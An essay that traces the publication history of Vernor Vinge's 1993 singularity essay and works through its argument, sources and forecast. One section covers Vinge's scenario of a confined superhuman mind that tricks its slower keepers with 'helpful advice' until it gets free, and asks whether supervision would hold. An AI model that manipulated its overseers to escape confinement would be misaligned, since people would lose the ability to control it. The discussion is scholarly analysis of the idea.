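# Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the technological singularity and the places that published it

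## Who Vinge was and why the place of publication matters

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is a twelve-page essay about minds with more than human intelligence. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, expected technology to produce such minds within about thirty years and thought the human era would end shortly after. Two very different publishers printed the essay. NASA included it in *Vision-21* (1993), the proceedings of a symposium that one of its research centres had sponsored that March in Westlake, Ohio. *Whole Earth Review*, a quarterly of the Californian counterculture with an office in Sausalito, near San Francisco, published a revised version that winter.

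The next paper in the NASA volume is about exploring Mars with remotely operated machines, and later ones cover rocket engines and microwave power. The Winter 1993 issue of Whole Earth Review printed Vinge's article after pieces on child abuse, the case for less schooling and the troubles of French small farmers. Someone who reads the essay in the NASA volume will probably take it for speculation among aerospace engineers, while in Whole Earth Review it looks like a product of the San Francisco Bay Area and its enthusiasms.

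The difference matters because people still argue about where the hopes and fears surrounding AI came from, and Vinge's word is in daily use. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a speech titled "Inside the Event Horizon" at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October 2026. In *Import AI 477* (2026), the issue of his newsletter that carried the speech, he wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". Popular Science's obituary, *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*, credits Vinge with influencing technology executives as well as other writers.

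Critics have grown suspicious of such forecasts. James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay in the magazine Noema, criticizes technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe. Although the idea's origin can't show whether the forecast is right, it affects how strong this criticism looks. The criticism looks stronger if the idea came from the same regional industry that now sells the machines, and weaker if mathematicians and novelists with no AI to sell worked it out earlier in other places.

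### Vinge's life and work

Vinge was born in Waukesha, Wisconsin, on 2 October 1944. He studied mathematics at Michigan State University, where his father taught geography, and received his bachelor's degree in 1966. He then earned a master's degree (1968) and a doctorate (1971) from the University of California, San Diego. San Diego State University, where he taught, lists him as an emeritus professor of computer science, with the years 1972 to 2000. The 1993 paper gives his department as mathematical sciences, but he specialised in computer architecture and distributed computing, in which many machines share one task, according to Stewart Brand, the founder of the Whole Earth Catalog, who introduced the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge therefore had professional knowledge of the hardware whose steady improvement was the main basis for his forecast.

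Vinge was a published writer before he moved to California. His first story, "Apartness", appeared in the British magazine New Worlds in June 1965. "Bookworm, Run!" followed in the American magazine Analog in March 1966. It is about intelligence raised artificially by connecting a brain to computerised stores of data. Vinge listed that story among the essay's sources, so at least part of the argument seems to go back to his student years in Michigan.

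His reputation dates from *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers who meet in a shared virtual world. In *Vernor Vinge, innovative science fiction novelist, dies at 79*, written for The New York Times, Sandomir (2024) said it gave "an early glimpse of what became known as cyberspace". *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is a murder mystery on a future Earth that, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Vinge, Vernor*, "has long ago been left behind by an evolving humanity". Brand wrote that the idea of the Singularity had haunted him since he read that novel, and he later asked Vinge for an article on it. The fiction therefore directly helped get the essay into a Californian magazine.

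*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) shared the 1993 Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize, with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*. Vinge set it in a galaxy of concentric zones with different physical laws. Near the core no intelligence can exist, Earth's region allows only limited AI, and superhuman minds flourish farther out. The zones allow characters of human intelligence to exist in the same universe as almost godlike beings. This relates to Vinge's complaint in the essay that writers who tried to extrapolate honestly now felt "an opaque wall across the future".

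He retired from teaching in 2000 to write full-time. Two more of his novels won Hugos, and the second, *Rainbows End* (2006), is set in a near-future San Diego. He died in La Jolla, California, on 20 March 2024, aged 79. The cause was Parkinson's disease, according to the Locus obituary *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024).

### The three main terms

Vinge used "superhuman intelligence" to mean any intelligence that exceeds human intellect, whether or not it is artificial. A computer might have it, as might a large network together with its users, a person joined very closely to a machine, or a person with a biologically improved brain.

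The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes. Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

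The Singularity is Vinge's name for what happens once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. He described it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a function or theory no longer yields usable results. Ten years before the essay, in the science magazine Omni, he had compared the coming transition to the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

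Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and did not think fast technical change alone qualified. Without superhumanity, he thought, progress would bring only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. Others soon used the word more loosely. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, under *Singularity*, quotes a 1989 story in Analog that uses the term for a time when technology changes so quickly that people are overwhelmed by the effort to keep up. Anyone looking for earlier versions of the idea has to decide which sense to trace, because a thinker who foresaw very rapid change did not necessarily foresee minds greater than ours.

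Good's explosion also differs from Vinge's Singularity. The explosion is a loop in which machines design machines, and the Singularity is the break in human affairs that such a loop could cause. Vinge thought that enhanced people or networks could also cause that break.

### The printings

Vinge had used the word "singularity" well before 1993. In a 2001 interview with Locus, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a forerunner of the 1993 essay, a piece of some 900 words for the January 1983 issue of Omni. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, the list he kept on his university web page, he calls the Omni piece "My first in-print fling at the Singularity".

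- 30–31 March 1993: Vinge presents the paper at the VISION-21 symposium in Westlake, Ohio, which the NASA Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored.
- 1993: NASA prints it as the first of the featured papers in Conference Publication 10129, beginning on page 11. This is the NASA text.
- Winter 1993: Whole Earth Review, No. 81, prints a shortened revision, "Technological Singularity", beginning on page 88. This is the magazine text. An online transcription that preserves Brand's introduction dates the issue 10 December.
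- Later, online: Vinge keeps the NASA text on his San Diego State page. A copy of the magazine text, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), appears on the Carnegie Mellon University page of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had also spoken at the symposium.
- 2013: the publisher Wiley reprints the essay in *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology that Max More and Natasha Vita-More edited. The opening of this reprint, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), follows the magazine text.

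Vinge described the magazine text as only "slightly changed", and people who cite the essay often treat it and the NASA version as one text. An online bibliography's entry for Vinge (1993), *The coming technological Singularity*, gives the publication as Whole Earth Review, pages 88 to 95, but its abstract contains the phrase "I argue in this paper", which Vinge cut from the magazine text. The SF Encyclopedia also pairs the NASA title with the Sausalito magazine, and it gives the year Vinge presented the paper, 1993, but not the place. The mistake is minor, but it leaves out Ohio, and a reader who relied on either reference could reasonably conclude that the essay first appeared in a countercultural quarterly north of San Francisco.

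### Four meanings of "origin"

The Californian origin claim is that ideas about superhuman AI and its dangers began in California's technology culture. It is related to the "Californian ideology" that Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described in 1995, and to Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's critique of the movements they group under the acronym TESCREAL.

Vinge's essay is a useful test because so much of its paper trail survives, but its "origin" can mean where the author lived, where he first presented the argument, where its ideas came from, or who spread it. Each meaning requires its own evidence, and for this essay the evidence points to more than one place.

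The essay is Californian in the sense that Vinge lived there. He had studied and taught in San Diego for about twenty-five years when he wrote it. But San Diego is near the Mexican border, more than 400 miles from Silicon Valley, and Vinge worked for a public university, not a computer company. The distance should not count for too much, since people can write to each other. Vinge thanks John Carroll, a colleague at San Diego State, and Howard Davidson of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker in Silicon Valley, for discussing a draft with him. One acknowledgement is weak evidence of influence, but it does show that he was not completely isolated from the industry.

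Judged by where Vinge first presented it, the full essay comes from Ohio. He recalled in 2001 that NASA had asked him to give a talk on the subject, so the agency prompted him to write it. If "the argument" means the idea rather than the finished paper, the 1982 panel and the article in Omni, a New York magazine, came first.

Vinge's ideas did not necessarily come from the place where he lived, since a writer can draw mostly on books from elsewhere. His numbered references include Good's paper, a tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann and a good deal of science fiction. Readers can use them to check where he said his ideas came from, but not to learn what he absorbed from conversation or which books he read and left out.

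Whole Earth Review is the obvious Californian candidate for having spread the essay. Its 1994 masthead lists the publisher as POINT, "a California nonprofit corporation", at 27 Gate Five Road, Sausalito, and the back pages of the Winter 1993 issue already had the title "Gate Five Road". Sausalito is not quite in Silicon Valley, which lies at the other end of San Francisco Bay. Other copies circulated from elsewhere, including the one on Moravec's page in Pittsburgh.

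These distinctions determine what a defender of the Californian origin claim has to prove. Brand's invitation to Vinge is good evidence that Californians made the Singularity famous, and the next step is to find out how many readers came to the essay through the magazine. The invitation doesn't show that Californians thought of the idea first, because by Brand's own account, when he asked Vinge for an article, Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject to the symposium in Ohio.

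## What the essay argues, step by step

Vinge's argument starts from a trend in computer hardware and ends with a claim about ethics. He moves fast and jokes a good deal, so it helps to have the steps of the NASA text in order before testing any of them:

1. Technology can produce superhuman intelligence by at least four routes: computers, networks, human-machine links and biology.
2. Computer hardware, on which all but the biological route largely depend, has improved steadily for decades.
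3. Superhuman intelligence will therefore probably arrive within about thirty years.
4. Greater intelligence speeds up progress, including progress in making still greater intelligence, so a runaway follows and human forecasts stop working.
5. Every advance in automation gives somebody an advantage over competitors, so no government or law can prevent the runaway.
6. Physical confinement would fail, and built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals.
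7. People can therefore neither prevent nor contain the Singularity, and the outcome could be as bad as extinction. They may still be able to influence how it begins.
8. Intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising human ability through computers, networks and interfaces, is probably an easier road than AI, though not clearly a safer one.
9. Even the best outcome would alter the self so much that present ideas of good and evil would no longer fit.

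People who mostly liked Vinge's idea produced an early and unusually detailed set of criticisms. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people for comments and published the thirteen he received, with Vinge's answers. He invited seven people whose work Vinge had cited in the essay, including Good and Moravec, but none of them sent comments. Those who did mostly took machine minds for granted. Vinge noticed this because the people he usually talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human, and he made part of the sceptics' case himself.

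### From hardware to a date

Vinge cited Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) for the hardware trend and called the curve of the past few decades "amazingly steady", but gave no figures for it. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this kind of claim for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

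In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. According to Vinge, the participants disagreed about how far computers fell short of the human brain. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the brain might be as much as ten billion times more powerful than the computers of the time.

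Those gaps can be converted into dates by counting doublings. Each tenfold increase takes log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings, so three orders of magnitude take about 10 doublings and ten orders take about 33. Vinge gives no doubling time, so eighteen months is an assumption, and the last column shows how much the dates depend on it.

| Gap in 1992 | Doublings needed | Parity at 18 months each | Parity at 24 months each |
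|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | about 10 | 2007 | 2012 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | about 33 | 2042 | 2058 |

Moravec's ten to forty years, counted from the workshop, run from 2002 to 2032. If hardware power doubles every eighteen months, that range corresponds to gaps of roughly two to eight orders of magnitude between existing hardware and the brain. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 falls inside Moravec's range, which is a problem for Vinge because he was predicting something greater than the brain, while Moravec was estimating only when hardware would match it. Vinge also expected so many false starts in developing the software that self-aware machines would have to wait for hardware "substantially more powerful" than a human's. At the slow end of Moravec's range, hardware would only match the brain two years after Vinge's window closed.

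The ten-order gap gives a date of 2042, but Vinge thought a gap that large might well mean the singularity would never happen. Chip design was growing more complex, and if engineers could not automate it, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s. The world would then have superb signal processing but no machine that ever "woke up". He compared this to the golden age without further progress that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969. The best reply to the neuron argument is probably that a machine need not reproduce everything a neuron does, because much of a cell's internal activity serves to keep the cell alive.

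Vinge also treated the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a reason for confidence that it would arrive, but having several routes adds confidence only if they can fail independently. In notes from 2003, printed with the essay in *The Transhumanist Reader*, Vinge added that even the biological route depends indirectly on better hardware. A long stall in hardware progress would therefore have slowed all four routes.

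### From hardware to a mind

Two of the objections Vinge mentions deny that faster computers would ever amount to minds. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding is not a computation. He relied on Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose said that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so can't be working by those rules. The usual reply is that the mathematician sees this only by assuming the rules are consistent, and nobody can know that about the rules of their own thinking.

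The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering written Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The answers are good, but the man understands nothing, and Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. Vinge offers little argument about whether machines can have minds. He reports that the workshop's participants generally thought minds could exist in nonbiological material, and his source note recommends a critique of Searle's article that was printed with it in the anthology *The Mind's I*. In "Could a Machine Think?", the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland set out the classical reasoning behind the workshop's view, which is that a machine's material has nothing essential to do with which function it computes, so the brain's way of computing it shouldn't matter either.

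Even if Searle is right, the runaway could happen, because a machine that designed better machines without understanding anything would still have designed them. His argument matters more for the end of the essay, where Vinge discusses what a superhuman self would be like. Penrose's argument is a more serious objection to the runaway, since he thinks mathematicians do things that no computer can. But it leaves open the biological route, and possibly the routes that join people to machines.

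Vinge later decided that he had left out the best objection. In the 2003 notes, he wrote that people might build computers with enough raw power and still fail to organise the parts into anything superhuman. His half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" states that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware doubles every eighteen months, its logarithm grows by a fixed amount in that time, so exponential progress in chips would yield only linear progress in what they can do. He had first offered the law in his 1998 replies, where he admitted it was "a bungle" because he could not say what "effectiveness" measured.

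He kept returning to this possibility. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), his notes for a computing conference, includes a future in which hardware and software reach an equilibrium and programmers choose between "software archeology" and reinventing the wheel. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) describes an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which large software projects collapse, buyers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can exploit, and manufacturers slow down even though they haven't reached a physical limit.

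In 1998, Vinge also said he would bet on failure if people went on building large systems by deterministic engineering. If very powerful computers instead began to work by non-deterministic, biological methods, he thought the Singularity was likely on its way, and that in ten or fifteen years the best systems might be easiest to describe as animals. Neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule, overtook hand-built programs at recognising images around 2012, and today's leading AI systems descend from them. The software objection is therefore much weaker by Vinge's test.

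### From faster to better

Vinge argued for the runaway by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the world, one generation at a time. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can test solutions in their heads. Vinge thought that a machine running such simulations even faster would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals.

That is an argument about speed, and elsewhere Vinge says that speed is not enough. He distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is better in kind. He doubts that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. Presumably a fast human mind could get stuck similarly. Vinge therefore needs a separate argument that weak superhumanity would lead to strong, and he offers little beyond Good's point that designing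 machines is itself an intellectual task.

Several of the 1998 commentators criticized this gap. Alexander Chislenko remarked that if engineers can model only a small insect's intelligence, a million times more memory and speed will only give them many very fast insect-level intelligences. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, found weak superhumanity easy to imagine but saw no reason for the strong kind to follow soon. He noted that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not worked out how to raise it.

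Hanson objected that improvements get harder. If, for example, the first redesign of a mind takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an endless series of redesigns fits within twenty years. If each redesign takes as long as the last, or longer, there is no such explosion. Hanson expected diminishing returns because people make the easy improvements first. IQ scores had risen over the twentieth century without accelerating, and decades of better computer aids had made engineers more capable without speeding up Moore's law.

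A defender of Vinge can answer that the improved mind did not rebuild itself in either of Hanson's examples. Schooling may raise test scores, but the next generation's brains have the same design, whereas Good's machine would change the designer in each round. This makes Hanson's examples imperfect evidence, but it doesn't show that returns would be high. *New report*, the announcement of a later paper on "intelligence explosion microeconomics", treats "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue and notes how little formal work existed on Good's thesis. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. By that definition, a superhuman machine that could not create a more intelligent one would not produce a singularity.

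Vinge remained confident that the change would be quick. In 2001 he told The New York Times that the "big leap of faith" was getting a machine to human level, after which something much better might take "maybe 36 hours". In a 2008 article excerpted by Gizmodo, he based this view on the rise of humans among the animals and on fast-spreading malicious software such as the Slammer worm. The worm is weak support because it spread by copying itself, and the copies were no more intelligent than the original.

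More also argued that a fast mind would still have to wait for the rest of the world, including experiments, money and slower colleagues. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford likewise thought that anyone who got far ahead would have to deal with everybody else to command physical power. Vinge replied to Benford that such beings would soon have their own infrastructure. He wrote to More that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one.

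### Whether anyone could prevent it

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might be impossible, but thought that if it could happen, it would. He argued that work would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage. Laws forbidding such advances would only ensure that someone else made them first.

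This explains why each competitor would be tempted to carry on. It leaves open whether competitors could agree to stop and check on one another, which would depend on how conspicuous the work is and how much a cheat would gain from a short lead. A treaty has some chance if the work takes enormous installations, but almost none if anyone with a good workstation can do it. Vinge's best support for thinking a ban would fail is the variety of routes to superhuman intelligence. In notes for a lecture, Vinge (2010) estimated that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were contributing, many without knowing it. The essay includes office networks and better prosthetic limbs as steps along the way, and it is hard to imagine a ban wide enough to cover both.

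Vinge was wary of how attractive the conclusion was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young enthusiast and later a prominent campaigner against building superhuman AI, wrote in Hanson's collection that the Singularity was both good and certain to happen. Vinge found this appealing, but observed that many successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true. By 2007 he was calling the Singularity the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome", which allows that a nuclear war or some other disaster could come first.

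The 2003 notes contrast a "hard takeoff", which takes a few hundred hours, with a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or longer. The worst case Vinge could think of was a race between two states with rival secret projects, which would compress decades' worth of espionage into the last few hours and surrender all human judgment. Each side would be acting on the essay's own reasoning that a competitor will get there first. Such a race becomes more likely if enough people believe prevention is futile.

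### Confinement and built-in rules

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, agreed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that superhuman machines were near. He thought people could use them safely by confining them physically or giving them rules. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with little access to data, and your keepers think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

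The prisoner would live through a million weeks, or about 19,000 years, in one of the keepers' weeks. Ten years of planning would take a little over five minutes of the keepers' time. They could hardly supervise such a mind while it was thinking. They could ignore its advice, but then they would have no reason to run the machine.

The same ratio would also slow the prisoner's access to information. If a keeper typed one word a second, the prisoner would wait eleven and a half days of its own time between words. It would have plenty of time to think but little new information, and time alone wouldn't reveal how a lock works or what would fool a guard. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of years of its own. The thought experiment is better evidence that supervision would be difficult than that escape would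 be certain.

Vinge also argues against relying on rules like Isaac Asimov's Laws, the fictional commands that keep robots obedient. He thinks any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. He offers no evidence for this. Customers may prefer a machine that does as they tell it, and AI companies now train their models to refuse certain requests and still keep their customers. Those models are not strongly superhuman, however, and Vinge's worry is more convincing where a rule forbids exactly what would win a war or a market.

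### How bad it could be

Vinge thought the post-human era could be "pretty bad". Extinction is one possibility, but he suspected there might be worse, and compares it to the ways people treat animals. A superhuman world would still have work for minds of roughly human ability, inside machines or as parts of larger minds. Some of these might only process signals, while others might seem quite human but have a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. These minds might be the closest thing left to humanity. Vinge also offers a more hopeful idea from Good, a "Meta-Golden Rule" of treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you, though he admits that most of his friends did not believe in it.

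The physicist Michael Nielsen doubted that superhuman machines would bother to dominate people. He thought they might want different resources, much as humans and bacteria share a planet without either displacing the other. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that such minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck on Earth with humans.

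### Intelligence amplification and the chess teams

If people can't stop the Singularity, they might still be able to start it well, just as a small push can determine how an avalanche begins. Vinge saw intelligence amplification (IA) as one way to do this. He thought it was probably easier than AI because humans already embody solutions to the hardest problems, and building on a working mind should be simpler than learning what a mind is and then making one.

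Some of his projects sound ordinary now, such as portable network access, software that lets a team work as a "combination organism", and decision-support programs that take guidance from the user as well as giving it. He considered the Internet the fastest-moving project and thought it might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. Other projects would connect computers directly to the brain. A link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, and a link to the optic nerve might carry a million, if surgeons could place a huge web of electrodes precisely enough. Because a fully developed brain would be so hard to connect, he proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow with the interface already in place.

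Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification (IA) was clearly safer than AI, but could not conclude that it was. A reader of the draft warned him that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans inherit millions of years of deadly competition, and that a mind built from nothing might be more benign.

Chess offers the clearest test of these proposals. Programs in 1993 could already beat almost everyone, and Vinge suggested admitting teams of a person and a computer to tournaments, to encourage research on combining the two. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue the year before, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each consulting a computer. Vinge noted in 2003 that Kasparov had developed such matches as "advanced chess", but that as far as he knew general tournaments still did not admit such teams.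 In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online event open to any mixture of people and programs, ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. That looked like excellent evidence for intelligence amplification (IA), since the amateurs' advantage was how well they directed their computers.

Vinge was right that a human and a chess program could together beat either one alone, but the advantage did not last. Programs kept improving, and a person now adds little to a top program in an ordinary game. In correspondence chess, where players may consult computers for days over a move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so people may stay useful for longer in work where someone has to choose the goal. Vinge said something similar in 2010, when he borrowed the novelist David Brin's idea that the human part would supply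 desires and aims and the computer the processing power.

### Strong superhumanity and the self

The last part of the essay supposes that everything goes well. Humans become their own successors, anyone who prefers to stay unchanged is treated kindly, and lives last as long as the universe can support them. Vinge thought even this would be deeply strange. A mind that never grows can't live forever, because within a few millennia it would only be repeating itself, like a looped tape, while one that does grow may feel little kinship with the person it once was. In *Singular Visionary*, a 2010 interview in Wired, he said he dreamed of being much smarter and living forever, then asked whether someone who became twice the person they are now would still be the same person.

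Strongly superhuman beings could communicate much faster than speech allows, and could copy or merge parts of themselves to suit a task. Vinge saw this as another difficulty, because ordinary ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds that exchange information slowly. Once two people can merge and separate again, it is no longer obvious who made a promise or who is to blame for breaking it. He still expected some ethics to apply, perhaps with rules that distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

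The commentators of 1998 objected most often to the claim that humans could not understand the world after the Singularity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything about that world, nobody has a reason to bring it about one way rather than another. This is a problem for the essay, which urges people to set good initial conditions. Hanson disputed the comparison with animals. He argued that a goldfish can't understand people because it can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and groups of them already run systems too complicated for any one member to understand. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for clever people who might otherwise have thought about the subject.

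Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he thought it was more defensible to say that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively harder to understand than past progress. He described a superhuman that people could partly imagine. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because a vast number of unconscious processes would support it. If the milder claim is right, people can still try to plan for such a future, though not very well.

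### The forecast in late 2026

The essay contains more than one deadline. *Anticipating the singularity* (2008), a blog post, counted thirty years from 1993 to reach 2023, then added that Vinge's text allows until 2030. In the abstract, Vinge predicts only that "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years, with the end of the human era to follow shortly after. In the body of the essay, he applies the thirty years to the creation itself, then gives 2005 to 2030 to be more specific. In another passage he writes as if these events were twenty years off, which would have meant 2013. The 2030 limit is the fairest one to hold him to because he offered it as a clarification, though he said only that he would be surprised by a later date and gave no probability.

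Vinge stood by his predicted date range. He called it reasonable in 2003 and told an AI conference in 2010 that he still expected the Singularity on that schedule. He also became more exact about what would count as the Singularity. In the 1993 essay, he required "greater than human intelligence" without saying in which respects. When Blaschke interviewed him for the magazine Strange Horizons, he spoke of beings smarter than humans in every way that humans are smart and creative. In his 2007 and 2010 talks, his definition required creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension".

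As of December 2026, the window has four years left. The best AI systems can do research-level mathematics and long programming jobs, sometimes better than specialists, but their abilities are still uneven and "every dimension" is a demanding standard. High test scores would not have settled the matter for Vinge. In 1993 he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he did not call that the Singularity. His account also requires superhuman intelligence to drive progress, so the ability to run a research programme without people would count for more than any test result.

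Nothing like Vinge's 36 hours has happened, although he meant them to start only once a machine reached human level. Events so far look more like the soft takeoff he hoped for. His lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), describe a transition that takes years and whose exact beginning and end are "a matter of debate". Jack Clark's statement in October 2026 that the early stages have begun fits that description, which makes it hard to confirm or refute. Vinge's 1998 replies suggest two signs that would help: unemployment that persists, as opposed to jobs moving between sectors, and leading research groups that no longer run short of scientists and engineers. Economists can measure the unemployment, but AI companies are best placed to know about the research groups.

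## Where the essay's ideas came from

Vinge tells the history of his idea in about a page. He starts with a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, moves on to I. J. Good's 1965 paper, and ends with science-fiction writers who found they could no longer see past the near future. He also lists 30 numbered sources, so readers can work out how much of his material came from California.

### Von Neumann's remark

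Von Neumann grew up in Budapest and worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, from 1933. After he died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico, wrote a long tribute, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

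Vinge introduces Ulam's account of a conversation with von Neumann as a paraphrase, then adds that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". Ulam's wording doesn't establish that. Ulam quotes von Neumann wondering whether people might lose interest in science, but the next sentence, about the singularity, has no quotation marks, so the word could be Ulam's. Ulam doesn't date the conversation, but Vinge places it in the 1950s.

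Ulam also wrote quickly because he had a deadline, as he explained to Robert Oppenheimer, the Institute's director, when he sent him a draft on 30 December 1957. The correspondence between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) includes that draft, and the sentence already has its published wording there. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word.

Both mathematicians would have known "essential singularity" as the technical term for a point near which a function of complex numbers approaches no limit, not even infinity. The function e^(1/z) has one at z = 0. As z nears zero, the function grows without bound through positive numbers and shrinks towards zero through negative ones, while along the imaginary axis its values keep moving around a circle. Picard's theorem states that in any neighbourhood of such a point, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with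 at most one exception. If either man meant the term strictly, the comparison was more about unpredictability than speed, which is close to how Vinge used the word. In a 1995 Wired interview recorded by Elon University, he said he called the event a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

Vinge added the idea that superhuman intellect would cause the singularity. He thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. That is a reasonable reading of one sentence, but it may underrate von Neumann. Ulam's tribute also describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata and his growing interest in the nervous system, so von Neumann had thought about machines and brains together. Ulam doesn't connect that work with the singularity remark.

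### Good's paper

Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the war. When *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) appeared, he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good worked in Britain, but his paper also had American connections. He wrote in a footnote, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, that he based the paper on talks at the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. He also thanked a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that works for the American government.

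Vinge's essay was first presented in Ohio and Good's paper partly in Los Angeles, but Good had the main idea before he went there. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) finds the idea of an intelligence explosion in something Good wrote in 1959. He also quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. Vinge does not list Turing among his sources, so the British part of the history goes back further than those sources suggest.

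Good wrote partly as an advocate. His opening sentence, as reproduced on organism.earth, is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and expected it to need a very large artificial neural network. Vinge quotes Good's passage about machines designing better machines and then the twentieth-century forecast, with an ellipsis between them. The omitted text includes Good's comment that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously", which would have suited Vinge's next step.

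Vinge thought Good had described the runaway correctly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good's only proviso was that the machine be docile. Vinge answered that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can use a person.

Vinge's most important change to Good's argument was to turn a proviso about docility into the main problem. Good had seen the danger but gave it only half a sentence. Vinge's comparison with animals is weaker than it looks, because rabbits didn't design people and had no chance to decide what people would want. A machine's builders do have that chance, but it helps them only if they know how to use it and the machine's successors keep the same aims. Good later became more pessimistic. James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013) reports that in 1998 Good suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be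 "extinction".

### The writers who could not see ahead

Vinge suspected that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep to what science allows, felt the problem first because they have to describe the future in detail. In the 1930s, Olaf Stapledon could put godlike minds millions of years away in *Star Maker*. By Vinge's time, careful extrapolation put them within a human lifetime. He thought that even an empire spread across the solar system, a standard setting for adventure stories, now belonged to a world after humans.

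Vinge learned early that it is hard to write a character much cleverer than the author. In notes to his collected stories, he recalled sending a story about an amplified human to John W. Campbell, the editor of Analog. Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

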